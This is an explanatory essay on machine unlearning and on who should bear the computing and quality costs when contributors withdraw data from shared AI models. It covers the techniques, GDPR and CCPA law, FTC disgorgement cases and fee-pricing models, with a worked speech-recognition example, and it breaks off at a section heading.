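# Who should bear the cost when people withdraw their data from a shared AI model

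## What removing data does to a shared model

Companies, hospitals and research groups train AI models on data that many people supplied, such as recordings, photographs, medical records and text. Some of those people later want their data removed. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act often let individuals require an organisation to erase their personal data, and copyright disputes and expired licences lead to similar demands. Removing data from a finished model costs money and can make the model worse for everyone who uses it, sometimes much worse for one group. Who should bear these losses is a question of economics and fairness as much as engineering, and it has several incompatible answers.

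A contributor is a person or organisation whose data a developer used to train the model. Removal means taking that data, and its influence, out of the trained model. The need for this arises in practice. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email that one of the researchers received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, and the researchers could no longer use their data. By then scientists had trained thousands of models on Biobank records.

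### Why deleting the file is not enough

A modern speech or language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The parameters start out random. A training program takes a small batch of examples from the pooled data, measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with batch after batch, often going through the whole dataset several times.

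Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, name this as one of the main reasons why removal is hard. If a contributor's recording appears in the five-hundredth batch, it changes the parameters from which every later step starts. Subtracting the recording's own small update would leave those later steps unchanged. The order of the batches is also random, so it is hard to work out what the parameters would have been without the recording.

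Erasing the recording from the developer's disk therefore changes nothing in the model, as *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) points out. The model can still retain specific personal details. Researchers have extracted accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early language model. Ginart and colleagues note that, on some readings of the law, continuing to use a model trained on deleted data could be illegal.

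### Retraining, shards and approximations

Retraining is the sure way to remove a contributor's data from a model. The developer discards the model, deletes the contributor's data from the dataset and trains again from a new random starting point. This works with any learning algorithm, as long as the developer still has the rest of the data, so Ginart and colleagues treat removal as purely a problem of computational efficiency.

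Retraining is also the standard for judging every other method. Two training runs on the same data give different parameters, because the starting point and the order of batches are random, so it makes no sense to ask whether a cheaper method reproduces *the* retrained model. The comparison has to be between the whole range of models that each procedure might produce. Write D for the full dataset, F for the data to be removed, Train for the training procedure and Remove for the cheaper method. The method achieves exact unlearning if

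Remove(Train(D), D, F) has the same probability distribution as Train(D without F).

An inspector who saw only the resulting parameters could then do no better than guess whether the contributor's data had ever been in the training set.

A model can meet the standard for exact unlearning and still handle the removed material well. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of simple shapes, from which the developer removes two circles and a star. The retrained model still classifies the removed circles correctly because plenty of other circles remain, but it misclassifies the star because few other stars remain. Exact unlearning removes only what the model could not have learned from the remaining data. Even full retraining can reduce accuracy, as Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge, if a large share of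 the data is removed or if the removed examples were especially typical.

Machine unlearning is any method that aims for roughly the result of retraining at lower cost. The best-known method that still meets the exact standard is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a small model on each, independently of the others. The models answer queries by voting. Each contributed example is used to train only one model, so only that model needs retraining if the example is withdrawn. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a copy of the parameters before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the withdrawn example was added.

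For a single request, dividing the training data into s shards of r slices each gives a best-case speed-up of (r + 1) × s / 2 over full retraining, or 510 times with 20 shards and 50 slices. Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of only 4.63 times on a dataset of shopping records after eight requests, and 2.45 times on photographs of house numbers after eighteen. This is partly because several requests usually affect several shards. Eight requests spread at random over 20 shards affect nearly seven of them on average, and each of those needs some retraining.

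SISA also reduces accuracy, because each small model is trained on only a twentieth of the data and voting recovers only part of the difference. On the two simple tasks, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, it fell by 19.45 points for a speed-up of only 1.36 times, although starting from an already trained model cut the loss to about two points. Every user gets the less accurate model from launch, even if nobody ever withdraws their data. Adding shards reduces the computation needed for each removal but leaves the developer with more models to train and store, a trade-off that *SoK* (2026) describes as still unresolved.

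Sharding also doesn't help a developer who did not plan for it. Its more promising descendants build the separation in from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built from modules. Each data owner trains a module on their own text alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model, and a routing component picks a few modules for each piece of input. An owner can withdraw by having their module switched off, without any retraining. Switching off the module trained on news made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. The results also suggest that modularity need not reduce quality much. The modular model averaged 47.8 across 24 tests, while a comparable model trained on everything together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with about twice as much.

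Approximate unlearning keeps the trained model and shifts its parameters to about where retraining without the withdrawn data would have put them. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) describes a way to do this in one step. The developer uses the slope and curvature of the error around the current parameters to estimate how far the best-fitting parameters would move without the withdrawn data, shifts the parameters by that amount, and adds random noise to mask the remaining difference. If m of n examples are removed, the result before noise is within a distance proportional to (m/n)² of the retrained model, whereas an unchanged model can be off by an amount proportional to m/n. When one example in a hundred is removed, these distances are 0.0001 and 0.01, up to constants. The proof assumes that the error surface has a single lowest point, which is not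 true of deep neural networks. The paper also proves that the approximate methods known at the time fail when the developer used the withdrawn data to choose the model's settings, as developers commonly do.

Two numbers, ε and δ, limit how far approximate unlearning can differ from retraining without the withdrawn data. For any set of possible models, the probability that the unlearning method produces a model in the set can be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small amount δ. The same bound must hold with the two probabilities swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. An ε of 0.1 lets the probabilities differ by about ten percent, apart from δ.

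Unlearning can be much faster than retraining. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining a small image model took 701 seconds on average, while the paper's own method took 60 and the fastest alternative took under 8, though the timings are rough. But unlearning does not always save computation. In *When to Forget?* (2025), Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues analysed how the best possible method performs on the hardest possible problem, assuming that the error surface has a single lowest point and that the method cannot see the withdrawn data. Depending on how much data is withdrawn and how strict the tolerance is, they found cases where no method beats retraining, cases where adding noise is enough, and cases where unlearning takes far less computation.

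Removing data from large language models is harder still. Training the public base model in FlexOlmo, which has seven billion parameters, took 512 high-end processors three days, or about 37,000 processor-hours, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters. Researchers broadly agree in surveys and position papers that exact unlearning is out of reach for most such models once they exist. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) adds that much of what researchers call unlearning in language models only stops the model from giving certain answers. If a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and then taught the model to refuse the questions in that collection, the model might still solve other hard problems because of those solutions. The contributor's data would still influence the model and benefit its users. In October 2026, *Modeling Deletion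 Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) still judged existing methods not yet suitable for large-scale deployment. For now, a contributor who wants real removal from a large model is asking for retraining, unless the developer built the model in detachable parts.

### The costs, and who is there to bear them

The easiest cost to understand is computing, which includes the processors, electricity and staff time needed for retraining or unlearning. The developer usually pays it. But in federated learning, where users train a common model on their own devices without handing over raw data, the users who stay do much of the work of removing the influence of those who leave.

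The other costs fall on quality. Unavoidable loss is the drop that remains even after full retraining, because the data is gone. Avoidable loss is the further drop that an imperfect unlearning method causes. If the model is worth V before removal, V* after full retraining and V′ after whatever the developer actually did, then

V − V′ = (V − V*) + (V* − V′),

with the unavoidable part in the first bracket and the avoidable part in the second. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*, report that models usually do perform worse after unlearning than after retraining, and that the gap can widen suddenly as removals pile up, which researchers call catastrophic unlearning. The second bracket can also come out negative. A model that beats its retrained counterpart may simply have kept some of what it was supposed to lose, so a developer who boasts of losing no quality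 may not have removed much.

The unavoidable damage from deleting data depends heavily on whether similar data remains. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, using artificial data made up of families of closely related records. They deleted one record, retrained the model, and measured the error on the deleted record as a fraction of the model's ordinary error. The median was 0.326 when the record had no relatives, 0.041 when one relative remained (about an eighth as much), and 0.020 when fifteen remained. The test measured only the error on the deleted record in a small prediction problem, so it doesn't show how much users of a large model would lose.

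Four parties have a stake in these costs: the contributors who withdraw, the contributors who stay, the users who gave no data, and the developer who built the model and decides how to remove data from it. Contributors may also use the model.

Economists call the effect that a departing contributor has on the other parties an externality, meaning an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. Pollution is the textbook case. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) lists externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. Externalities can be good or bad. A contributor who gives data for nothing benefits every user of the model, and that benefit ends when the contributor leaves. The dispute depends partly on whether losing it counts as being harmed.

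*Strategic Data Revocation in Federated Unlearning* (Ding, Wei and Berry, 2023) puts these effects into equations for federated learning. Each user's payoff is the logarithm of the total data left in the model (plus a constant for how well the user could do without it), minus a privacy loss that grows with the user's own remaining data, minus the computing needed to remove everyone else's withdrawals. One user's exit therefore lowers the model's quality for the others and adds to their computing work. Because the logarithm flattens out, the same exit lowers quality much less in a big pool than in a small one. Exits can also set off further exits when staying means extra work. When that work is negligible, exits instead give the others more reason to stay, since each remaining user's data becomes more valuable to that user. The weak point is the assumption that quality depends only on the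 amount of data, which leaves out the most harmful withdrawals, those by users who hold the only data of some kind.

### A speech model with three contributors

In an invented example, a developer offers a free speech recognition model to 100 users, of whom 90 speak the majority dialect and 10 a minority dialect. Three contributors supplied the recordings, A and B in the majority dialect and C in the minority dialect. The calculations are the same whether or not the contributors are also users. The model's total value to its users over a year, in units of money, depends on whose recordings are in it.

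| Recordings in the model | Yearly worth to users |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 60 |
| C alone | 20 |
| A and B | 80 |
| C and one of A or B | 90 |
| A, B and C | 110 |

A's and B's recordings largely duplicate each other. Either set alone gives the model a value of 60, and adding the other raises it by only 20. If A withdraws from the full model, its value falls from 110 to 90, because B's recordings still cover the same dialect. If both withdraw, the value falls to 20. That drop of 90 is more than four times the drop when only one of them leaves.

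Now suppose C withdraws and the developer retrains the model on A and B.

| | With C | Without C | Loss | Loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 majority-dialect users | 84 | 78 | 6 | about 0.07 |
| 10 minority-dialect users | 26 | 2 | 24 | 2.4 |
| All users | 110 | 80 | 30 | 0.3 |

The majority users lose a little, because C's recordings had also helped the model with their speech. The minority users lose nearly everything they had. Each loses 2.4, which is 36 times the loss of a majority user, and the ten of them together bear 24 of the total loss of 30. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* reports experiments with a similar pattern, in which performance drops for a group when most of the withdrawn data comes from it. The size of such losses in real models is harder to determine.

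The entire loss of 30 is unavoidable, given the recordings that remain. If the developer had skipped retraining and used a cheap approximate method that left the model worth 75, the additional loss of 5 would be avoidable. Computing costs are extra. Because users pay nothing for the model, none of this appears in a bill or refund. C can leave without noticing the effect on the ten, who have no obvious person to complain to.

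Some people would charge the developer, who chose to build a product on data that its owners could take back. Others would charge C a removal fee, because they think people should bear the costs their choices impose on others. Those who want C's recordings kept could instead pay C to leave them in. Another view divides both gains and losses among contributors according to how much their data added to the model. Some hold that the ten minority-dialect users have to be protected first, whoever pays. Others would spread the cost over everyone through a common fund, as insurance does.

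## The view that the developer should pay

Charging the developer is the answer closest to existing law. It also keeps withdrawal open to people who couldn't pay for it. Kolpakov's *The AI right to unlearn* describes erasure as self-determination, a person's authority to decide when their past stops defining them. If C had to pay 30, the yearly loss to the speech model's users, only a contributor with 30 to spare would have that authority. The price would also be highest for people whose data is unlike anyone else's, and such data is often the easiest to trace back to its owner.

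Similarly, under the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent does not count as freely given if the person cannot withdraw it without detriment. If a developer recorded C with consent and then billed C for withdrawing it, the charge would cast doubt on the developer's original permission to use the recordings.

The expense of retraining is also a poor reason to give people less than they are owed. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, distinguish three kinds of system: those that never learned something or forgot it exactly, those that forgot it imperfectly, and those that retain it but suppress it in their output. They argue that people may sometimes deserve the first kind, even though developers tend to call it infeasible.

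The right to withdraw data doesn't settle who pays for the withdrawal. Voting is also a right, and taxpayers fund polling stations. The argument for charging the developer is that it collects whatever the model earns and can spread the cost over many users. It also knew when it gathered the recordings that the law lets people take them back, so it could budget for removals, whereas C has no idea what retraining costs.

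The most persuasive reason for this view is that the developer alone decides how to build the model, and that decision largely determines what a removal costs. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For the computing costs of removal, that is plainly the developer.

Developers can prepare for withdrawals in several ways. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Amazon's cloud division, describes training first on data nobody will ask to withdraw, such as synthetic data, and adding riskier data late, so that retraining can restart from a copy of the model saved late in training. Another design puts small add-on modules over a safe core, which lets the developer drop a single example immediately but lowers accuracy. Splitting the data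 among many submodels, as SISA does, also slows the model's answers.

They also point out that a retrained model can behave differently enough from the old one, even when the data is the same, to break software that other businesses have built on it. They think frequent retraining would make most large systems practically unusable. Modular designs are less affected because most of the model stays the same.

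Article 25 of the GDPR already requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, taking account of the available technology and its cost. It does not require them to build models in detachable parts, but a regulator could use it to argue for such a duty.

Developers can also handle requests in batches, which makes a fair individual fee hard to set because each contributor's share would depend on how many others left around the same time. Suppose one retraining of the speech model costs 15. If C is the only person to leave that month, C owes 15. If fourteen others leave too, the developer retrains once and each person owes 1.

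### What the statutes require

*CHAPTER III* of the GDPR, as published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, sets out individual rights. Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased without undue delay on any of six grounds. These include that the organisation no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, and that the person has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. Article 21 lets people object to uses based on the organisation's "legitimate interests". The organisation must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

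The exceptions to erasure cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims. A hospital's research model might qualify, but a commercial speech product probably would not, because the list includes neither expense nor loss to other users. The law does take expense into account elsewhere. An organisation that has published the data may consider cost when deciding how to alert others who copied it, and Article 19 excuses an organisation from notifying recipients if that would take disproportionate effort. Neither provision limits the duty to erase the data an organisation holds itself.

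Article 12(5) makes all of this free of charge. An organisation may refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee based on its administrative costs, only if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for instance because the person keeps repeating it. It would be hard to call the 30 that users lose an administrative cost.

The California Consumer Privacy Act similarly lets people require a business to delete personal information it collected from them, free of charge and normally within 45 days. It has a comparable exception for unfounded or excessive requests and a longer list of exemptions, including one for some internal uses the person would reasonably expect. The business may not give worse service or charge higher prices to people who use their rights, but it may pay people to let it keep their data. The deletion right does not cover data that a developer scraped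 from someone else's website, since the developer did not collect it from the person.

Both laws protect only individuals. If C is a radio station, it has to rely on its contract, though the people whose voices it recorded keep their own rights.

### Whether a model's parameters contain personal data

The duty to erase covers personal data, so it applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority said that a large language model stores none, which would limit erasure to the developer's files and the model's outputs. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed in part. It held that authorities should judge case by case whether a model is anonymous (Society for Computers and Law, *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, 2024), and that information from the training data may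 remain "absorbed" in the parameters. California settled the question by statute, and since January 2025 its definition of personal information has extended to AI systems capable of outputting it.

If the data is in the model, the next dispute is whether a person can insist on retraining. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) sets out two positions. One group of legal scholars argues that Article 17 supports a demand for full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. The French authority, the CNIL, says the very high cost of retraining may in principle justify refusing the request. It also suggests that developers can often show that they cannot identify a particular person inside a model, which under Article 12(2) excuses them from acting. Grasshoff and colleagues call this exemption a dangerous loophole if regulators read it too broadly.

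The CNIL's position is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 17, which has no exception for expense. It may rest on the developer's freedom to conduct a business, which authorities should respect under the GDPR's preamble. In practice, it shifts the burden back to the contributor, whose data stays in the model.

The EU is also rewriting parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and the final negotiations cannot start until it does.

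According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news summary by KIberblick, the Council's version would let developers train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. People would keep the right to object whatever the legal basis. The campaign group noyb replies in *AI* (2026) that this right applies anyway and that the new article requires no real safeguards.

The change could matter a good deal to someone in C's position. Withdrawing consent leads to erasure only if the developer has no other legal ground, and the new article would make another ground easier to find. C would then have to object under Article 21, and the developer could answer that it had compelling reasons, perhaps citing the ten users who depend on C's recordings.

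The package also directly addresses the cost of removal, but only for sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a model by accident. Developers would have to erase this data when they found it or, if they could not, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An earlier text from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), gave having to re-engineer the model as an example of disproportionate effort. This legislative text uses the same reasoning as the CNIL, and it leaves the data in the model.

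The planned changes to fees are narrower. According to *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*, from the legal news service Mondaq, the Commission wanted to let organisations charge for or reject abusive requests from people to see their data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would weaken the right of access. The reported changes do not include a fee for erasure.

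### When the developer took the data unlawfully

In the example so far, C gave the recordings lawfully and then changed their mind. The developer did nothing wrong, so the argument for charging it rests on control and foresight. The argument is simpler when a developer gathered data without permission, since it is hard to see why anyone else should pay to undo the wrong.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete such data and also to destroy the models they built with it. Lawyers call this remedy model disgorgement or algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making wrongdoers give up their profits. In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy any algorithms derived from them.

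In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had switched on facial recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid 1.5 million dollars and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

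A 2023 case falls between lawful and unlawful use. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for years and had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests. Amazon paid 25 million dollars and accepted a ban on using recordings covered by such requests to create or improve its products. Whether or not Amazon made the recordings lawfully, its alleged fault was in how it handled requests to delete them.

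European authorities have similar powers. *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, summarises the European Data Protection Board's list of possible measures for unlawful training: a fine, or erasure of part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The authority must keep the measure proportionate and consider whether retraining would be enough instead. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, if the developer can show that it has since made the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not make later use unlawful.

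Destroying a model hurts people who did no wrong. Suppose the developer had recorded A without permission. Retraining the speech model on only the recordings of B and C would cut its yearly worth from 110 to 90, a loss of 20. Destroying it and leaving users with nothing would mean a loss of 110, more than five times as much, for the same wrong. In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), Daniel Wilf-Townsend makes the legal argument that model deletion, as applied, takes no account of how much the illicit data contributed to the model, so it can be a grossly disproportionate penalty and can discourage useful technology. He wants courts to consider how culpable the developer was, how the hardship falls on each side and whether a narrower order would work. Tiffany Li argues in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) that start-ups may suffer more from the remedy than large companies.

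Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), also want the remedy to match how serious the breach is, with remedies ranging from targeted unlearning to destroying the model. But they warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability.

The argument for harsh remedies is that they deter. A developer that takes recordings without permission loses nothing by trying if the only risk is having to take them out again. If it gains 20 from A's recordings and regulators catch one such developer in four, the penalty must be at least 80 before taking them stops being worthwhile. That is a good argument for a large penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty has to be destroying the model. A fine of 80 on top of retraining would also deter, and the users would lose only 20. Destroying the model makes more sense when the developer cannot pay, or when the model itself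 causes harm, as a face recognition system built from stolen photos might.

### Withdrawal as bargaining power

A different argument is that the damage caused by a withdrawal is legitimate pressure. In *Data Leverage*, Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and colleagues (2021) argue that technology companies depend on data from the public, and that people can use this dependence to influence how the companies behave. People can withhold or delete their data, which the paper calls a data strike, deliberately supply misleading data, or give their data to a competitor.

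On this view, charging contributors for the loss they cause is like billing strikers for lost production. A worker who resigns owes the employer nothing for being hard to replace, and C should owe the developer nothing either. Charging C a fee of 30 for a loss of 30 would remove C's leverage. The developer should bear the loss because it can end the dispute by offering better terms. Contributors, like workers, can gain leverage by organising. A and B have little leverage separately, because each can stand in for the other, but a great deal if they leave together.

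Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows how contributors might use such power. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of labelled Māori speech from volunteers. It declined to hand the recordings to outside companies and instead used them to build its own speech recognition, so its community kept the data and the benefit.

The comparison with strikes is weaker where the service is free. A strike is supposed to hurt the employer, but when C leaves the speech model, ten users lose 24 and the developer may lose nothing. Those ten take no part in the negotiations. Many countries' labour laws restrict strikes in services on which lives depend, and a similar limit might be reasonable for a model that doctors use to read scans. Vincent and colleagues' argument is strongest against a company that profits from its model, when contributors act together and the people who bear the loss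 broadly support them. It applies less well to a single person who leaves for private reasons and wants nothing from the developer.

### Whether the developer really bears the cost

A developer that has to pay may pass the cost on to users. Suppose C leaves, and the developer retrains at a cost of 15 and recovers the money by charging each of the 100 users 0.15 a year. A majority-dialect user's benefit falls from about 0.87 to 0.72. In the minority-dialect group, which is the worst off, the model without C is worth only 0.2 to each user, so the same charge takes three quarters of that benefit and leaves 0.05.

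Supporters can reply that passing costs on is partly the purpose, since it spreads an expense too large for one person over many people who benefit. The developer also has a reason to economise, because a rival with a cheaper removal method can charge less, and it need not charge everyone equally. But this reply assumes a market with rivals and paying customers, and many shared models have neither.

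The developer could also shut the model down, and users would then lose 110 instead of 30. One answer is that a business that cannot afford to respect its suppliers' rights should close, as a factory should if it cannot afford fair wages and safe machinery. This answer works for a company that keeps most of the value it creates, but a university or charity that gives its model away keeps almost none. A large bill could therefore close a project worth far more to the public than it costs to run. The argument from profit fails for such developers, and the case for some outside support, such as a fund financed by levies, is much stronger.

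Some developers refuse to delete people's data. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine from billions of photos taken from the internet. In 2021 the CNIL ordered it to stop collecting photos of people in France and to delete those it had. Clearview did not respond, so the CNIL fined it 20 million euros in 2022 and another 5.2 million in 2023 because it still had not complied. Heavier liability could make such refusals more common, because the more a removal costs, the more a developer gains by claiming that it cannot find the person's data.

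Grasshoff and colleagues also point out that companies adapt one another's models and pass them on, and that each usually knows little about the others beyond those it deals with directly. A person may get one company to erase their data's influence from its model while that influence survives in other models that neither the person nor the company knows about. Charging the developer assumes that someone can identify the right one.

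These are reasons to improve enforcement more than reasons to charge someone else. A contributor who had to pay would be no better at finding hidden copies. Authorities could require developers to record which data went into which model and who received it, and reject "we cannot identify you" as an excuse from a developer that chose not to keep these records.

The most serious weakness is that current law makes the developer pay for the removal but leaves the users with the loss. When C leaves, the developer pays 15 for retraining, but the users still lose 30, and neither the GDPR nor the California act gives them a claim for that loss. EU consumer law lets people end a contract for a digital service if a change makes it noticeably worse, but that does little for someone for whom no other model works.

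The developer should bear the avoidable part of the loss, such as the extra 5 from a cheap unlearning method, because it chose the method. The unavoidable 30 is harder to blame on the developer, which did nothing wrong by respecting C's wishes. But it chose to rely on one contributor for a whole dialect, and it could have foreseen the effect of losing them.

A duty to replace the data might therefore serve the ten users better than compensation would. If new recordings of the minority dialect cost 12 and restored everything C's had provided, the developer could include them in the retraining, which costs 15, and would spend 27 in all. C would leave freely, and the users would lose nothing once the new model was ready. The EU's AI Act, whose deadlines for high-risk systems have been delayed, gives some support to such a duty by requiring those systems to maintain appropriate accuracy. Grasshoff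 and colleagues note, though, that this requirement may also make developers of those systems more reluctant to remove data.

A developer cannot always pay to replace withdrawn data. It can pay more speakers of a dialect to record themselves, if enough are willing, but it cannot increase the number of patients with a rare disease. When those patients withdraw their data, the model's users bear the loss however much the developer has paid.

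## The view that people who withdraw should pay

Even if the developer pays for every removal, users bear part of the loss, and C has no reason to consider it. The ten minority-dialect users lose 24 whether C leaves because the recordings put C in danger or on a whim. A removal fee would give C a reason to consider their loss. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou set out the general idea of charging people an amount equal to the harm their choices do to others. They will then go ahead only if the choice is worth more to them than the harm it does to everyone else.

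C's removal costs the users of the speech model 30 a year. For simplicity, we can suppose the model has one year left in service and leave aside the cost of retraining for now.

| What erasure is worth to C | Free removal | Fee of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | C leaves, overall loss of 5 | C stays, no change |
| 40 | C leaves, overall gain of 10 | C leaves, overall gain of 10 |

The fee changes the outcome only in the first row, where free removal lowers total value by 5. In the second row, C leaves with or without the fee, so the fee only determines who bears the 30. The payment cancels out in the totals because someone receives what C pays.

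Who should receive C's payment depends on its purpose. A price is enough to stop C from leaving for too small a reason, even if the state keeps the money. But compensating users for their loss requires giving the money to them, and most of it to the minority-dialect speakers.

If the fee also had to cover retraining, at 15, it would come to 45, and a C who values erasure at 40 would stay. That might be the right outcome if nobody could remove the recordings for less. But if a model built in detachable parts would have let the developer remove them for 2, the fee would be 32, and C would leave. A fee based on the developer's actual costs can therefore deter contributors from leaving because the model was badly designed, and a fair fee would cover only what removal costs with a sensible design.

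### How Cui and Cheung set the fee

In *The Price of Forgetting*, the computer scientists Cui and Cheung (2024) propose charging contributors a fee to remove their data. They consider free removal unfair to the developer, which pays to unlearn the data and is left with a worse model. They also argue that an uncompensated developer has no incentive to unlearn honestly. Their scheme is a Stackelberg game, in which one party moves first and expects the others to respond in their own interest. The developer announces the same fee per item for everyone, and each contributor then decides how many items to remove.

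A contributor who removes x items gets a benefit of λ ln(x + 1), where λ measures how much that person cares about privacy. The logarithm makes each further item worth less than the one before: the first adds about 0.69λ and the tenth less than 0.1λ. After the fee the contributor is left with

λ ln(x + 1) − bx.

One more item is worth removing as long as its benefit, roughly λ/(x + 1), exceeds the fee b. The best choice is therefore x = λ/b − 1, kept between zero and the amount the person contributed. Someone with λ = 20 and ten images in the model removes four at a fee of 4, none at a fee of 20 or more, and all ten at any fee below about 1.8. When removal is free, everyone removes everything, however little they care.

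The logarithm implies that removing four images out of ten already secures two thirds of the possible benefit. But with voice recordings or photographs of a face, one remaining item may be enough to identify the person, so most of the benefit might come from removing the last item. People would then remove either all of their data or none of it, and the formula would describe their choices badly.

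The developer's cost has a part for lost accuracy and a part for computing time. Cui and Cheung estimated both by experiment. They trained small models on handwritten digits, small photographs and census records, removed from none to all of the data in steps of a tenth, and applied either full retraining or SISA, the sharding method. If contributors remove s items between them, the accuracy lost is approximately

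A(s) = A₁e^(A₂s) − A₃,

where the three constants come from fitting the curve to the results. The loss grows faster and faster. With the fitted value of A₂ that Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, take over from this work, removing the last tenth of the data costs about six times as much accuracy as removing the first tenth. The speech model has the same property, since A's departure costs 20 and B's departure after it costs 70.

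Computing time is zero if nobody removes anything. It jumps to nearly that of full training after the first removal, then falls linearly with further removals because the developer retrains on less data. Computing time followed the same pattern with SISA, because requests to remove even one percent of the data usually affect almost every shard. A charge per item fits this pattern poorly, since a person who leaves alone causes almost the whole expense but pays only for their own few items.

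The developer adds the two parts of the cost, weighting accuracy by α and time by β, and picks the fee that maximizes its profit, bs minus the cost. A higher fee earns more on each item and protects accuracy, but people remove fewer items. When the accuracy lost by removing even the first item outweighs the retraining time saved, profit has a single peak, and a program can find it by adjusting the fee in small steps until profit stops rising. Otherwise, the program splits the range of fees in two, searches each part and keeps the better result.

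### What the simulation found

Cui and Cheung simulated 6,000 contributors who had each supplied ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Values of λ ranged evenly from 0.5 to 30, and the share of contributors who knew they could withdraw varied from none to all. Under free removal, which represented the GDPR, everyone who knew they could withdraw removed all their data. Under a third rule, nobody could withdraw.

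Only the fee gave the developer a profit, while free removal brought heavy losses. The fee also produced the highest total when Cui and Cheung added the developer's profit to the contributors' payoffs. Free removal did badly on this measure once more than about three in ten contributors knew their rights. But that result depends on the assumption that everyone who may withdraw does so completely. Europeans have had a right to erasure under the GDPR since 2018, and most of them have not withdrawn their data from the datasets they appear in. The fee prevents much less loss when few people would withdraw anyway.

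Han and colleagues reran the pricing rule with ten contributors holding 6,000 items each and less weight on accuracy. The total was about 1,520, against 1,329 for free removal and roughly 950 when nobody removed anything. They treated the price as money paid to contributors for the data they leave in, which gives contributors the same incentive as a fee on the data they take out. The ranking stayed the same, although other pricing rules they tried came close to 2,000.

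Neither extreme is a strong alternative, and Cui and Cheung did not test a fee that only covers the developer's cost. A small example based on their formulas gives an idea of the difference. In it, one contributor has λ = 16 and ten images in the model, and each image removed costs the developer 4.

| Rule | Images removed | Contributor's gain | Developer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free removal | 10 | 38.4 | −40 | −1.6 |
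| Fee of 4, equal to the cost | 3 | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Fee of 8, the most profitable | 1 | 3.1 | 4 | 7.1 |
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The profitable fee does better than both extremes, as it did in the simulation. But it is twice the cost of removal, so it prevents two removals that would have been worth more to the contributor than they cost the developer. This is ordinary monopoly pricing, because only this developer can change the model and the contributor can't take the request to a competitor.

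A positive profit also means that the fee more than compensates the developer, which does better when people want to leave than when everyone is content to stay. In the simulation, the profit grew as more contributors learned of their rights, because the developer could raise the price. Cui and Cheung conclude that policymakers should inform more people, but the result also suggests that a developer could make money by collecting data that people will regret giving. For much the same reason, several American states have banned websites that post arrest photographs from charging to remove them.

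### Whose loss the fee repays

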